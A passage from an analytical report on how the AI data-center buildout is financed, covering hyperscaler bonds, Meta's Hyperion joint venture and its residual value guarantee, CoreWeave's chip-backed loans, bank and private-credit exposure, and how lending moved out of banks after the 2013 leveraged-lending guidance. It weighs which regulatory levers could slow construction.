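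An extra $231 million a year in interest is a serious expense for Oracle but not a reason to stop building. GlobalCapital put Oracle's expected 2026 capital expenditure at $50 billion, so the extra interest is less than 0.5% of a year's spending. Over ten years, it adds up to $2.3 billion. If investors had refused to buy the bonds at any price, Oracle would have been $10 billion short, which is 20% of its expected 2026 spending.

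Higher interest rates also stop fewer projects than a closed debt market, which stops every project that depends on borrowed money. With Treasury yields near 5%, Microsoft borrows at about 5.6% and Oracle at about 7.9%. A data center that Oracle expects to earn 11% a year is worth building at either rate. The difference in rates rules out only projects with expected returns between 5.6% and 7.9%. If a regulator added a percentage point to the interest rate on AI bonds, companies would therefore probably cancel some marginal data centers and still build most of the rest.

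But higher interest rates can eventually shut a weak borrower out of the bond market. Paying more interest leaves Oracle with less cash, which makes its credit rating harder to keep. S&P cut the rating in July because of rising capital spending, negative free cash flow and dependence on a few customers. One notch lower would put S&P's rating below investment grade. If the other agencies followed, many funds could no longer buy Oracle's new bonds, and insurers would have to hold more capital against them. This would also hurt OpenAI, because much of Oracle's debt pays for capacity it has agreed to build for OpenAI.

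Microsoft is in no such danger. *Storslam för Microsoft* (Söderlund, 2026) reports that the company has the highest possible credit rating and that orders for its bonds came to more than four times the amount on offer. Its new ten-year bonds carry a spread of 0.65 percentage points, less than the 0.85 it paid in 2017, before the AI boom.

### Borrowing abroad and selling shares

If the US bond market tightens, a hyperscaler can borrow in another currency. From January to early June 2026, the five companies sold the equivalent of $62 billion of bonds in euros, sterling, yen, Swiss francs and Canadian dollars, according to figures from the research firm CreditSights cited by GlobalCapital. That was 37% of their bond sales in that period. A single Amazon sale raised 14 billion Canadian dollars.

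A US limit on what insurers or mutual funds may own would not stop a German insurer from buying Alphabet's euro bonds. A limit on how much Alphabet may borrow would cover its debt in every currency, but none of the usual US financial regulators has general power to impose one on a technology company.

Foreign markets are only a partial replacement, because investors there worry about the same things. The average spread on Alphabet's euro bonds rose from 0.84 percentage points in May to 1.02 in its sale around the start of November. A company that borrows in euros must also repay in euros, so it needs enough European revenue or has to pay for protection against exchange-rate changes.

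Selling shares avoids debt. Alphabet set out to raise $80 billion in June 2026 and increased the sale to $84.75 billion a day later, the largest ever by a company already on the stock market. Berkshire Hathaway bought $10 billion in a private placement. Alphabet was worth about $4.6 trillion at the time, so the sale diluted existing shareholders by only about 1.8%. Alphabet owes no interest on ordinary shares and never has to repay them, and the extra equity protects its credit rating. Bank capital rules have little effect on such a sale. The SEC regulates the public part but, as with bonds, mainly by requiring disclosure.

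Weaker companies also get worse terms when they sell shares. Alongside its November bonds, Oracle sold 86.2 million new shares at $116 each, 11.2% below the previous closing price, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Prices $20 Billion in Stock and Senior Notes* (2026). At the closing price, Oracle could have raised the same $10 billion with 76.5 million shares. Alphabet may not be able to repeat its June terms, since its share price fell 13% the day after its third-quarter results.

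The companies could also issue hybrid bonds, which are repaid after ordinary bonds if the company fails. Rating agencies can count half their value as equity. GlobalCapital considers Oracle the most likely of the five to use them. The other four need too much money for hybrids to make much difference. US companies of all kinds issued only $44 billion in hybrids in 2025, about half of what Alphabet raised in its share sale.

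## Data centers financed off the balance sheet

A hyperscaler can have another company borrow for it instead of selling its own bonds or shares. Meta did this for Hyperion, a data center campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana. In October 2025, Meta (2025) announced a joint venture with funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl. The venture builds and owns the campus, and Meta rents it.

### The money behind Hyperion

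Blue Owl's funds own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The venture expects to spend about $27 billion on buildings and on long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. Each side has promised to pay in proportion to its stake, about $21.6 billion for the funds and $5.4 billion for Meta.

Meta contributed the land and some unfinished buildings. The funds contributed about $7 billion in cash, and the venture then paid Meta about $3 billion. These amounts imply that Meta's contribution was worth about $4.75 billion. Subtracting the $3 billion would leave Meta with $1.75 billion in the venture, a fifth of the combined total of $8.75 billion. Meta therefore turned well over half the site's value back into cash.

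Blue Owl's side borrowed most of its money. Morgan Stanley arranged more than $27 billion of debt and about $2.5 billion of equity through an SPV. The debt is larger than the funds' share of the building cost, presumably because the SPV pays interest for years before Meta pays any rent. PIMCO, which manages bond investments for clients including pension funds and insurers, bought the bonds along with a few other investors in a private offering. The bonds were rated A+, one notch below Meta's own rating. If the SPV pays one percentage point more than Meta would have paid, which is Van Nieuwerburgh's lower estimate, the extra interest on $27 billion is $270 million a year.

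The venture does not pay for chips. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI campus needs $2.6 billion of buildings and power infrastructure and $5.6 billion of computing equipment. At that ratio, $27 billion of buildings would hold about $58 billion of equipment, which Meta has to fund some other way. Meta has also enlarged the project. The infrastructure budget is now $50 billion, well beyond what the original venture covers, according to *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

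In July 2026 Meta used the same structure for a campus in El Paso, Texas, this time with the asset manager BlackRock. According to Meta (2026), the buildings and infrastructure will cost about $14 billion, BlackRock's funds own 80%, and lenders are providing $12.5 billion.

### Who loses if Meta leaves

Meta has agreed to rent all of Hyperion, but only for four years at first, with options to extend. Four years of rent would probably repay little of a $27 billion debt. To reassure lenders, Meta added a residual value guarantee, which is a promise to make up the difference if the campus is worth less than an agreed amount when Meta moves out. The guarantee is capped at $28 billion and covers the first 16 years of operation. According to Bloomberg's *Meta’s Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025), lenders competed so hard for the deal because of this guarantee.

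Meta has published the formula for El Paso. If Meta leaves and the guarantee's conditions are met, the most it can owe is

payment = agreed threshold − fair value of the campus at that time,

or nothing if the campus is worth more than the threshold. The threshold starts at about $13 billion, slightly more than the debt, and falls over time.

Suppose that Hyperion's guarantee works the same way and that lenders have first claim on everything the venture owns. Meta moves out when the threshold is $25 billion and the remaining debt is $24 billion. Demand for AI computing has collapsed, so the campus would sell for only $10 billion. Meta pays $15 billion, which brings the venture's assets to $25 billion. The lenders get back the full $24 billion, and the owners are left with $1 billion.

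In this example, Meta loses by far the most. Blue Owl's investors lose most or all of their equity. The lenders lose nothing, because their repayment depended on Meta's ability to pay, not on the future price of data centers. They could still lose money if Meta went bankrupt, if it left in a way that did not meet the guarantee's conditions, or if the SPV owed them money when the guarantee expired.

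Local electricity customers might also lose money. Louisiana's Public Service Commission is due to vote in December 2026 on the utility Entergy's plan to supply Hyperion with power. Alford and Jacobs (2026), in *‘LaPolitics’: Who pays if Meta bails on $50B Richland Parish project?*, report growing opposition from landowners and environmentalists. A vote against the plan could delay the campus more than a rule about its bonds would, because investors have already bought the bonds.

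### Why the debt is not on Meta's books

The main accounting test is control. Under US rules, a company generally has to include a venture's debt in its own accounts if it both directs the activities that matter most to the venture's results and could bear significant losses or receive significant gains. The guarantee exposes Meta to large losses, so the treatment of the debt depends on whether Meta directs those activities. Meta manages the construction and will manage the property, but it accounts for the venture as one it does not control.

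Separate accounting tests apply to the lease and the guarantee. A tenant records a lease liability only once the lease begins, and it covers the years the tenant has committed to plus any extensions it is reasonably certain to use. A four-year lease therefore creates a much smaller liability than a 20-year lease on the same building. Meta would have to record a liability for the guarantee if a payment became probable. According to *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), Meta's filings describe payments as "not probable".

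Meta may leave the campus but does not expect to pay for leaving, because it pays only if the campus has also lost enough value by then. If there were a 40% chance that Meta left and a 50% chance that the campus was then worth less than the threshold, the chance of a payment would be 20%. That is well short of probable, but a 20% chance of paying $15 billion is still a serious risk.

The Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that the SEC oversees, writes these tests. Stricter tests could move Hyperion's debt onto Meta's balance sheet but would not take money away from the project. The change would probably matter little to Meta's lenders, who already know about the guarantee. Reporting extra debt might do more harm to a company with a weaker credit rating, such as Oracle. Even a ban on these vehicles would not necessarily stop Meta, which could sell its own bonds instead, though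 it would lose some flexibility.

### The $3 trillion of commitments

Hyperion is a small part of what the largest companies have promised to pay. In November 2026 the Federal Reserve counted more than $3 trillion of commitments that Amazon, Alphabet, Broadcom, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Oracle do not report as debt. More than $1 trillion was for leases that had not started. The other $2 trillion or more was for guarantees and purchase contracts, including "take-or-pay" contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses what it ordered.

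The Fed published totals without a full breakdown, so Cape Fear Advisors recalculated the number from the seven companies' filings for dates around the end of June and got $3.18 trillion.

| Kind of commitment | Amount | Some of the largest items |
|---|---|---|
| Leases that have not started | $1.14 trillion | Microsoft, $329 billion |
| Purchase and supply contracts | $1.93 trillion | Alphabet, $707 billion; Nvidia, $279 billion |
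| Guarantees for other companies | About $115 billion | Alphabet, $51 billion; Broadcom, $29 billion; Meta, $28 billion |

Guarantees like the one at Hyperion are therefore only about 4% of the total, but they are growing quickly. In August, Nvidia guaranteed up to $105 billion at an Ohio campus that the developer SB Energy is building and OpenAI will rent. Nvidia would have to pay if the tenant became insolvent or failed to pay what it owed. Including this deal nearly doubles the guarantees, to $220 billion.

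None of these amounts is directly comparable with debt, as the Fed points out. The total is undiscounted, so a dollar due in 20 years counts as much as a dollar due tomorrow. A promise to pay $5 billion a year for 20 years adds $100 billion to the total, but at an interest rate of 5% it is worth about $62 billion today. Most of the payments are also for things the companies have not yet received. If a landlord never finishes a data center, the tenant would not normally owe rent on it, whereas a borrower who has spent a loan still has to repay it. The companies may also never have to pay anything under the guarantees.

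The total also includes some items that have little to do with AI, such as part of Alphabet's $707 billion, which covers content as well as energy and supplies. The same chips can appear in it twice, first in a hyperscaler's order from Nvidia and again in Nvidia's orders from its suppliers.

Adding the $3 trillion to the industry's debt would also double count, because Meta's rent repays Hyperion's bonds. Press reports often fail to separate debt from commitments such as rent. The figure in Webull's *Meta Platforms Has $420 Billion in Hidden Debt, and It’s Growing* matches the sum of $183 billion of leases that had not started and $238 billion of purchase commitments in Meta's accounts for March 2026. Only about $42 billion of those purchases were due in 2026.

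The leases that have not started may be the most useful part of the total for a government that wants to slow construction, because many of them are for data centers still under construction. A financial regulator cannot cancel a lease, but it may be able to make it harder for the landlord to pay for the rest of the work.

### Where banks and insurers enter

Hyperion needed relatively little bank money because Morgan Stanley sold the bonds to other investors. Many other landlords start with a construction loan and replace it with longer-term debt once the tenant has moved in. The Chicago Fed's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites a $7.1 billion construction loan for Stargate, a group of data centers for OpenAI. Such loans are a natural target for bank supervisors because the building earns no rent until it is finished.

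Banks also provide the SPVs with funding lines, which let a borrower draw money when it needs it. BIS warns that SPVs could come under pressure when they have to refinance their debts. A supervisor could create this pressure by discouraging banks from renewing funding lines, and this might affect data centers that are already running. The owner might then have to sell, but the new owner could keep the same tenant and chips, so the sale alone would not reduce anyone's computing power.

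Insurers enter later, when they buy the long-term notes. Lichtenberg reports that life insurers hold some of the riskier slices of data-center debt, along with high-yield bond funds and private lending vehicles. Meta's guarantee makes Hyperion's bonds safer, and also cheaper for insurers to own, because insurers need less capital for highly rated notes. States could raise that cost by requiring extra capital for notes that depend on a single tenant, whatever their rating. Insurers would then want higher interest, or would leave more of the notes to pension funds and foreign buyers.

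The Fed puts the total AI exposure of the largest US bank holding companies at close to $1 trillion. EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026) says this includes large technology companies, data-center developers, SPVs, private credit vehicles and utilities involved in the buildout. The figure therefore covers much more than lending for data centers, since a large technology company might not use its credit line to buy any chips.

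The Chicago Fed's earlier estimate was much lower. In late 2025, large banks had promised to lend about $450 billion to software, energy and semiconductor companies, which had drawn about $150 billion of it. The difference between the two estimates doesn't necessarily mean that bank exposure doubled in a year, because the Chicago Fed left out lending to private credit funds and other nonbanks, and it counted whole industries, including companies that have little to do with AI.

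On average, the promised loans equaled about 25% of a bank's Tier 1 capital. The Basel cap on exposure to a single borrower is also 25%, but these loans were spread across three industries, so the average bank was probably far below its legal limit for any one AI company.

The Fed can also act on this lending through its annual stress test, which estimates how the largest banks would fare in a severe recession. Banks with larger projected losses generally have to hold more capital. If the test included a collapse in AI demand, the banks that lend most to the industry would probably face higher requirements. Fed chair Kevin Warsh said in November that staff had started modeling AI scenarios, including one in which the technology disappoints. The Fed would not need a new law about AI to make the test tougher, because keeping banks safe is already part of its job. But for now, it describes the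 banking system as sound and resilient.

### The $38 billion loan package

The best evidence that exposure limits can restrict lending is a $38 billion loan package for data centers in Texas and Wisconsin that Oracle is leasing. The Decoder's *Building AI data centers is becoming a stress test for banks*, drawing on Financial Times reporting, reports that JPMorgan and the Japanese bank MUFG spent months trying to sell parts of the loans. Some banks reportedly offered them to nonbank buyers at a discount. Data-center loans had become so large that individual banks were reaching their limits on lending to one kind of borrower.

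These were the banks' own internal limits, not the legal ones. Under the Basel cap, one bank could hold the entire $38 billion if it had at least $152 billion of Tier 1 capital, and JPMorgan has far more. Supervisors could make the legal limits matter more by treating Oracle and the landlords that depend on its rent as connected borrowers.

The banks' difficulty selling the loans left them with more risk than they wanted, but it does not seem to have delayed the two sites. The package was already financing the sites while the banks looked for buyers, and a bank that has committed to a construction loan normally cannot withdraw just because it wants to hold less of it.

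Any delay would more likely affect the next project. A bank stuck with $10 billion of Oracle-related loans has less room for another one, so the next landlord may have to wait, pay more or find a different lender. The higher price alone would probably not stop many projects. If the banks sold loans at a 2% discount and recovered the loss from the next borrower over five years, that borrower would pay about 0.4 percentage points more a year. Borrowing across the industry continued to grow through October 2026, which suggests that most projects found financing, although a national total could hide delays at individual sites.

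Banks can also free up room to lend without selling loans. In a significant risk transfer, a bank keeps the loan on its books but pays investors to take some of the losses if the borrower defaults. For example, a bank with a $10 billion loan might pay a credit fund to cover the first $1 billion of losses, and the borrower might never notice. Regulators decide how much capital relief a bank gets for these deals, so they could make them less attractive. They would have more trouble preventing a fund from buying the loan.

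The funds and insurers in these deals have limits too. Frank Benhamou of the investment firm Cheyne Capital considers data-center risk transfers riskier than most, because they involve only a handful of operators and construction can fail or go far over budget. If investors like Cheyne stopped buying when banks had reached their lending limits, landlords without a guarantee as strong as Meta's would probably be the first to stop building.

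## Private credit and loans secured on AI chips

Hyperion's bonds pay for buildings rather than chips. CoreWeave rents most of its data centers and borrows to buy the chips inside them. It owed about $46.9 billion at the end of September 2026 (Dina, 2026, *CoreWeave forecast rises as it rules out new unsecured debt for now*), up from $21.6 billion nine months earlier. Lenders will supply this much largely because big technology companies have signed contracts to use the chips.

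### An $8.5 billion loan to serve Meta

Meta had agreed to buy at least $19 billion of computing from CoreWeave, according to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026). CoreWeave needed chips to provide it, so one of its SPVs, CoreWeave Compute Acquisition Co. VIII, agreed on March 30, 2026 to borrow up to $8.5 billion. CoreWeave's *Form 8-K* (2026), an SEC filing, sets out the main terms.

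This is a delayed-draw loan, so the SPV draws the money in stages as it buys equipment, until June 2027. It pays interest on what it has drawn and a fee of 0.5% a year on the rest. Converge Digest reports that about $7.5 billion was available at first and that the remainder would follow as the equipment reached "stabilization", which in project lending usually means steady operation and income.

Lenders normally finance only part of the chips' price, a share called the advance rate, and the neocloud has to cover the rest. CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report* says its earlier chip loans are limited to a percentage of the purchase price, based on the depreciable cost of the servers, but doesn't give the percentage.

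The SPV repays the loan from what Meta pays for computing. After the drawing period, the SPV's income after costs must be at least 1.15 times the loan payments due. If that income just meets the test, it could fall by 13% (1 − 1 ÷ 1.15) and still cover the payments. The loan ends in March 2032, but the filing uses an average life of 3.14 years to set the fixed interest rate, so lenders expect much of their money back well before then.

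If the SPV defaults, the lenders can claim nearly everything it owns, as well as the SPV itself. They have little claim on CoreWeave, which guarantees the loan only against certain "bad acts". Some problems with the SPV's main contracts also count as defaults, so the lenders may be able to act before it misses a payment.

The customer's credit seems to matter more to lenders than CoreWeave's. In July 2025 CoreWeave announced a $2.6 billion loan to buy equipment for serving OpenAI. CoreWeave guaranteed that loan in full, and the interest rate was 4 percentage points above SOFR, a benchmark rate for overnight dollar loans. The rate on the Meta loan is only 2.25 points above SOFR, despite the weaker guarantee. Market conditions may explain some of the difference, since the loans were eight months apart, but Meta has a strong credit rating and OpenAI had no public rating.

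### When chips lose value faster than expected

Suppose an SPV borrows $8 billion to buy $10 billion of chips, an advance rate of 80%, and repays $1.6 billion a year for five years. The lenders expect the chips to lose a fifth of their original price each year. Then a better chip comes out, and the old ones lose 35% of their remaining value each year instead.

| End of year | Loan outstanding | Expected value of chips | Actual value of chips |
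|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $6.4 billion | $8.0 billion | $6.5 billion |
| 2 | $4.8 billion | $6.0 billion | $4.2 billion |
| 3 | $3.2 billion | $4.0 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | $1.6 billion | $2.0 billion | $1.8 billion |
| 5 | $0 | $0 | $1.2 billion |

If the customer stopped paying at the end of the second year, the lenders could sell the chips for $4.2 billion and would lose about 12% of the $4.8 billion outstanding. The actual loss would probably be larger, because a customer is most likely to stop paying when demand for computing has fallen and other owners are selling chips too. If the customer kept paying, the lenders would be repaid in full whatever happened to chip prices.

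That protection is weaker when the loan lasts longer than the contracts. In August 2026 CoreWeave (2026) closed another $2.6 billion loan, which runs for about five years, while the customer contracts behind it average three. In the example, the SPV would still owe $3.2 billion after three years, and repayment would depend on finding new customers for aging chips. The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Closes $2.6 Billion AI Loan at Wider Spread* (2026) puts the interest at 5.5 points above SOFR, 3.25 points more than on the Meta loan. The difference adds $84.5 million a year on $2.6 billion, though some of it may reflect customers with weaker credit than Meta.

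### Who lends, and under what rules

MUFG and Morgan Stanley led the Meta loan, with help from Goldman Sachs and JPMorgan. Blackstone's credit and insurance business was the anchor investor, and Pulse 2.0's *CoreWeave* mentions other asset managers and insurers. These lenders face different US rules even when they hold parts of the same loan.

| Lender | Rules that apply | Bank rules that do not |
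|---|---|---|
| Private credit fund | The manager generally registers with the SEC and reports to it | Capital requirements, exposure limits, stress tests |
| Business development company | SEC disclosure, and a legal cap on borrowing | Capital requirements that vary with risk, exposure limits, stress tests |
| Insurer | State capital requirements and investment limits | Bank capital requirements, bank exposure limits, the Fed's bank stress tests |
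| Bank | Capital requirements and exposure limits, plus stress tests for the largest | None |

A business development company (BDC) is a fund that invests mainly in smaller private companies, and many BDCs sell their shares to the public. US law lets a BDC borrow at most about $2 for every $1 of its shareholders' money, so shareholders fund at least a third of its assets, far more than at a typical bank. The limit is the same for all types of borrower, and tightening it only for AI loans would probably take an act of Congress. BDCs are unlikely to be a main source of multibillion-dollar chip loans, since they mostly make smaller ones.

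Insurers are a more promising target. The Meta loan is rated A3 and A (low), well inside investment grade, but states could require insurers to hold extra capital against chip loans whatever their rating, as they could for single-tenant data-center notes.

The table does not cover some lenders, such as equipment manufacturers. At the end of 2025, CoreWeave owed $3.8 billion under financing agreements with equipment manufacturers, about 18% of its debt. A manufacturer that lets a customer pay over three years is in effect making a loan, but bank capital rules generally do not apply to it.

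Chip loans are also becoming easier to sell. In May 2026 CoreWeave arranged a $3.1 billion loan that its law firm described as the first of its kind to be publicly syndicated, or offered to a wide group of investors. According to Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises CoreWeave on $3.1 Billion Loan Facility* (2026), investors can trade it afterward. If a rule made banks give up such a loan, other investors could buy it, and CoreWeave would not lose any money.

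### The bank loans behind private credit

Private credit funds borrow from banks too. *Bank Lending to Non-Bank Financial Intermediaries* (Leigh, Levin and Talbi, 2026), a Federal Reserve Bank of Boston study, found that US banks' loans to nonbank financial firms had reached $1.7 trillion by the first quarter of 2026. That was 12% of all bank loans, up from less than 1% fifteen years earlier. Including unused credit lines, banks had committed $2.7 trillion. Loans to nonbanks had grown by about $500 billion since late 2024, partly because new reporting instructions made banks relabel existing loans.

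The eight largest and most interconnected US banks made 63% of these loans. The Fed supervises all eight, so it could affect most of this lending without tracking down thousands of funds.

A bank that lends to a private credit fund usually gets its money back before the fund's investors do. Suppose a fund has made $100 million of loans and moves them into a separate company. The company borrows $65 million from a bank, and the fund's investors supply the other $35 million. If the loans lose $20 million, the investors lose 57% of their money and the bank loses nothing. The Financial Stability Board's *Report on Vulnerabilities in Private Credit* (2026) describes arrangements like this, in which the investors' share is usually 30% to 40%.

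The investors accept the greater risk because the bank loan raises their return. If the fund's loans earn 9% a year and the bank charges 6%, the investors earn

($9.0 million − $3.9 million) ÷ $35 million = 14.6%

before fees and losses. The bank benefits as well. Some banks treat such a loan as an investment in a securitization, a pool of loans divided into slices of differing risk, and this can require less capital than an ordinary loan. Defaults are rare, too. Leigh and colleagues found a default rate of about 0.1% on bank loans to nonbanks in early 2026, compared with 1.4% on commercial and industrial loans.

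In many of these arrangements the bank also decides how much it will lend against each of the fund's loans, with less for riskier ones. If the total it will lend drops below what the fund has already borrowed, the fund must make up the difference or default. Banks therefore know a lot about what the funds own, and a supervisor could ask them how much of it depends on AI chips.

### Estimates of private credit

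The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of financial authorities internationally, estimates that private credit totaled $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion at the end of 2024, with about $1 trillion of it in the US. Estimates of how much banks lend to these funds vary much more:

- Data from the FSB's members show about $220 billion of credit lines, including unused amounts.
- Commercial data suggest $270 billion to $500 billion.
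- The Federal Reserve's *Leverage in the Financial Sector* implies about $650 billion at the end of 2025, but this includes private equity funds.
- Leigh and colleagues count nearly $1.3 trillion, which covers private equity funds and a broad group of business lenders.

The FSB's member data have large gaps. The euro area figures come from 12 banks and leave out unused credit lines, and the UK figure is probably too low.

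None of these estimates shows how much of the money goes to AI. The FSB also defines private credit narrowly, as loans that nonbanks negotiate directly with medium-sized companies. An $8.5 billion loan from a large group of banks and investors to an SPV that owns chips does not fit that definition, so a regulator who relied on the FSB's total could miss much of the lending that pays for chips.

### Which developers rent from neoclouds

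CoreWeave states in its annual report that "nine of the leading ten model providers" rely on its cloud. This reliance could be anything from a small experiment to a developer's main training site. Filings give the value of some contracts but not what share of a developer's computing those contracts cover.

Meta has committed more than $35 billion to CoreWeave, according to Fortune (2026). About $21 billion of this is for an order running from 2027 to 2032, and Meta's commitment depends on CoreWeave delivering the service, according to the filing text at Boardroom Alpha. The $35 billion is about 8% of the $421 billion of future leases and purchase commitments in Meta's accounts for March 2026, though the comparison is rough because Meta may already have paid some of it. Still, CoreWeave looks like a useful extra supplier that Meta could do without.

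OpenAI probably depends on neoclouds more than Meta does, since it rents most of its computing. But it also rents from Microsoft and Oracle, and the loan announcement does not show how much of OpenAI's work runs on CoreWeave's chips.

CoreWeave's size limits how much any developer could have depended on it. At the end of 2025, its data centers had about 850 megawatts of active power, about a sixth of the 5 gigawatts that Meta plans for its Louisiana campus alone. CoreWeave has grown since then, but China Securities forecasts that neoclouds will account for only about 5% of worldwide spending on AI infrastructure over four years.

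### How far a financial lever would reach

A government could try to restrict the private credit funds directly. The SEC's powers over fund managers are mainly for protecting investors, so limits on how much a fund may lend to AI companies would probably need new legislation. Equipment manufacturers and foreign lenders could still finance those companies.

Acting through banks would require less new law. If higher capital requirements made banks charge one percentage point more, the fund in the earlier example would pay an extra $650,000 a year on its $65 million loan. It could keep its investors' return the same by charging its borrowers 0.65 points more. A supervisor would have a larger effect by discouraging banks from lending against chip loans at all. The fund would then need another $65 million from its investors for every $100 million of chip loans. But bank credit lines make up only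 11% to 33% of private credit, according to the FSB's figures, so many loans might go ahead without bank money.

Higher interest alone has not stopped CoreWeave before. Its first big chip loan, from 2023, has an effective interest rate of 15%. The company now has far more debt, though, and an extra percentage point on all $46.9 billion of it would cost $469 million a year. That is more than half of what CoreWeave would earn in operating income over a year at its third-quarter rate of $207 million a quarter. A new rule would take years to have that much effect, because it would apply only to new loans.

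Blocking the customer's contract would probably prevent a loan like the one for Meta, but a financial regulator has no general power to stop Meta from buying computing. The regulator could make banks treat the SPV and Meta as connected borrowers. Meta could respond by buying the chips itself.

Customers can also replace the lenders. In November 2026 CoreWeave's finance chief, Nitin Agrawal, ruled out new unsecured borrowing by the parent company through 2027 at current yields. Its bonds, rated below investment grade, yielded about twice the 7% to 7.5% it expected to pay on its next contract-backed loan. Yet CoreWeave raised its revenue forecast and planned capital expenditure of $37 billion to $39 billion for the year. It expected customers to pay about $9 billion in advance over the following three months, equal to nearly a quarter of the year's planned capital expenditure. Customers were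 already becoming a major source of funding in the third quarter, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026).

A smaller neocloud without such customers might have had to stop building. Even for CoreWeave, the substitute depends on the customer's own funding. Meta can pay in advance from advertising revenue, while an unprofitable developer has to raise the money from investors first.

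## How lending moved when US bank rules tightened after 2013

In 2013 US regulators pressed banks to be more careful about lending to companies that already had heavy debts. The regulators were worried about bank losses, not AI. But economists have since studied where the loans went, and their research is some of the best evidence on what borrowers do when a rule applies only to banks.

### The guidance on leveraged lending

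A leveraged loan is a loan to a company with a lot of debt relative to its earnings. Private equity firms often use such loans to buy companies. On March 21, 2013, three agencies issued joint guidance on leveraged loans: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks.

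The *Interagency Guidance on Leveraged Lending* (OCC, Federal Reserve and FDIC, 2013) called for clear lending standards and limits on how much leveraged-lending risk a bank would accept. It also called for stress tests on the loans a bank planned to sell as well as the ones it kept (Federal Reserve, 2013). Otherwise, a bank could have arranged a risky loan, sold it to investors and ignored the guidance.

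In the best-known part, the agencies wrote that debt of more than six times a company's yearly earnings would raise concerns in most industries. They measured earnings as EBITDA (earnings before interest, taxes, depreciation and amortization), a rough guide to the cash available for debt payments.

At first, banks mostly kept lending as before. Hogan Lovells (2015), a law firm, cites research by the Treasury's Office of Financial Research on large new corporate loans. Loans above the six-times marker rose from about 15% of the total before the guidance to about 33% a year later.

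On November 7, 2014, the agencies published answers to banks' questions that made the guidance sound softer. According to Mondaq's *Update on Leveraged Lending Guidance* (2014), the agencies said that six times earnings was not a "bright line" and that they would consider it along with a loan's other features. Yet the largest banks began to pull back at this time, perhaps because the answers convinced them that examiners would apply the guidance.

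The guidance also had a legal weakness. Under the Congressional Review Act, agencies must send new rules to Congress, which can vote to overturn them. In October 2017 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the guidance counted as a rule. American Banker's *OCC, FDIC scrap 2013 post-crisis leveraged-loan guidance* notes that the agencies had never formally submitted it. Mayer Brown's *Leveraged Lending Guidance Withdrawn by OCC and FDIC* (2025) describes a November 2025 letter in which members of the House Financial Services Committee said examiners still kept enforcing it. A supervisor who used guidance to discourage AI loans could face the same challenge.

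The OCC and the FDIC withdrew the guidance and the 2014 answers on December 5, 2025. Orrick's *OCC and FDIC rescind old guidance and provide eight lending points* (2025) reports that the agencies acted partly because they believed past guidance had contributed to banks' loss of market share and to the growth of lenders outside regulatory oversight.

The Federal Reserve did not join the withdrawal and, according to Banking Dive, declined to comment at the time. Its website still carried the guidance in April 2026, though that doesn't show whether Fed examiners still apply it.

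### Where the loans went

In *Macroprudential policy and the revolving door of risk*, Kim, Plosser and Santos (2018) compared the largest and most closely supervised banks with other banks and with nonbank lenders, before and after the agencies acted. They found that the guidance mainly affected the large banks, and only after the clarification. Leveraged lending then moved to nonbanks.

Comparing lenders in the same market helps rule out other explanations. For example, oil prices fell sharply in late 2014, which made loans to energy companies riskier. That could explain an overall fall in leveraged lending, but not, by itself, why large banks lost business to nonbanks.

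The nonbanks do not seem to have had laxer lending standards than the banks. But they borrowed more from banks after the guidance, possibly to fund their new loans. The evidence that they used the money this way is indirect, because a lender can use borrowed money for many purposes. If they did, banks had partly replaced their loans to indebted companies with loans to the nonbanks that lent to those companies.

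Suppose a private credit fund takes over a $100 million loan from a bank and borrows $65 million from the same bank to do so. Lending records would show the whole loan leaving the banking system, but the bank would still be funding 65% of it.

Capital rules can encourage this swap. Before applying a capital requirement, regulators multiply each loan by a risk weight. An ordinary corporate loan has a weight of 100%, while a well-protected loan to a fund can have a weight as low as 20% if it qualifies as a securitization. With a 10% capital requirement, the bank needs

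- Direct loan: $100 million × 100% × 10% = $10 million of capital
- Loan to the fund: $65 million × 20% × 10% = $1.3 million of capital

The bank needs a fifth as much capital to lend a dollar through the fund as to lend it directly. Chernenko, Ialenti and Scharfstein, in *Bank Capital and the Growth of Private Credit* (2025), argue that incentives like this help explain why banks lend to business development companies instead of lending directly to the same borrowers. They also found that these companies hold much more capital relative to their risks than banks do. Private credit therefore did not grow simply because funds could lend with less of their own investors' money.

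Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has described the rise of private credit as a sign that regulators had overburdened banks. Former FDIC chair Martin Gruenberg pointed out that some nonbank lenders have large debts and close ties to banks. Both could be right, since rules can push loans out of banks and still leave banks exposed to those loans.

### A measured rate of leakage

A leakage rate is new lending by lenders outside a rule, divided by the amount that lenders inside it cut. The best-known estimate comes from the UK. In *Does Macro-Prudential Regulation Leak?* (2014), Aiyar, Calomiris and Wieladek used changes in the separate capital requirements that UK regulators set for each bank from 1998 to 2007.

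The capital requirements applied to British banks and the UK subsidiaries of foreign banks, but not to foreign banks' UK branches, which are legally part of the parent company and follow its home country's capital rules. When requirements rose, the regulated banks lent less and the foreign branches lent more, which offset about a third of the cut.

This estimate leaves out any companies that sold bonds or borrowed from a fund after losing a bank loan, so the total leakage was probably higher. Regulators have since limited the kind of leakage that the study measured. They did this partly through the countercyclical buffer, an extra capital requirement for periods of rapid lending. Under the current Basel standards, when one country raises its buffer, other countries' regulators apply the increase to their own banks' loans there. But the buffer covers all private lending, and no similar agreement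 exists for AI loans specifically.

The US guidance also reached the American branches of foreign banks. The OCC sent its withdrawal notice, *Leveraged Lending* (2025), to the branches it supervises as well as to American banks. A US supervisor could therefore press the American branch of a bank like MUFG, which helped arrange the $38 billion package for Oracle's data centers, even though Japanese regulators set the parent's capital requirement.

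### Leakage with fewer and larger borrowers

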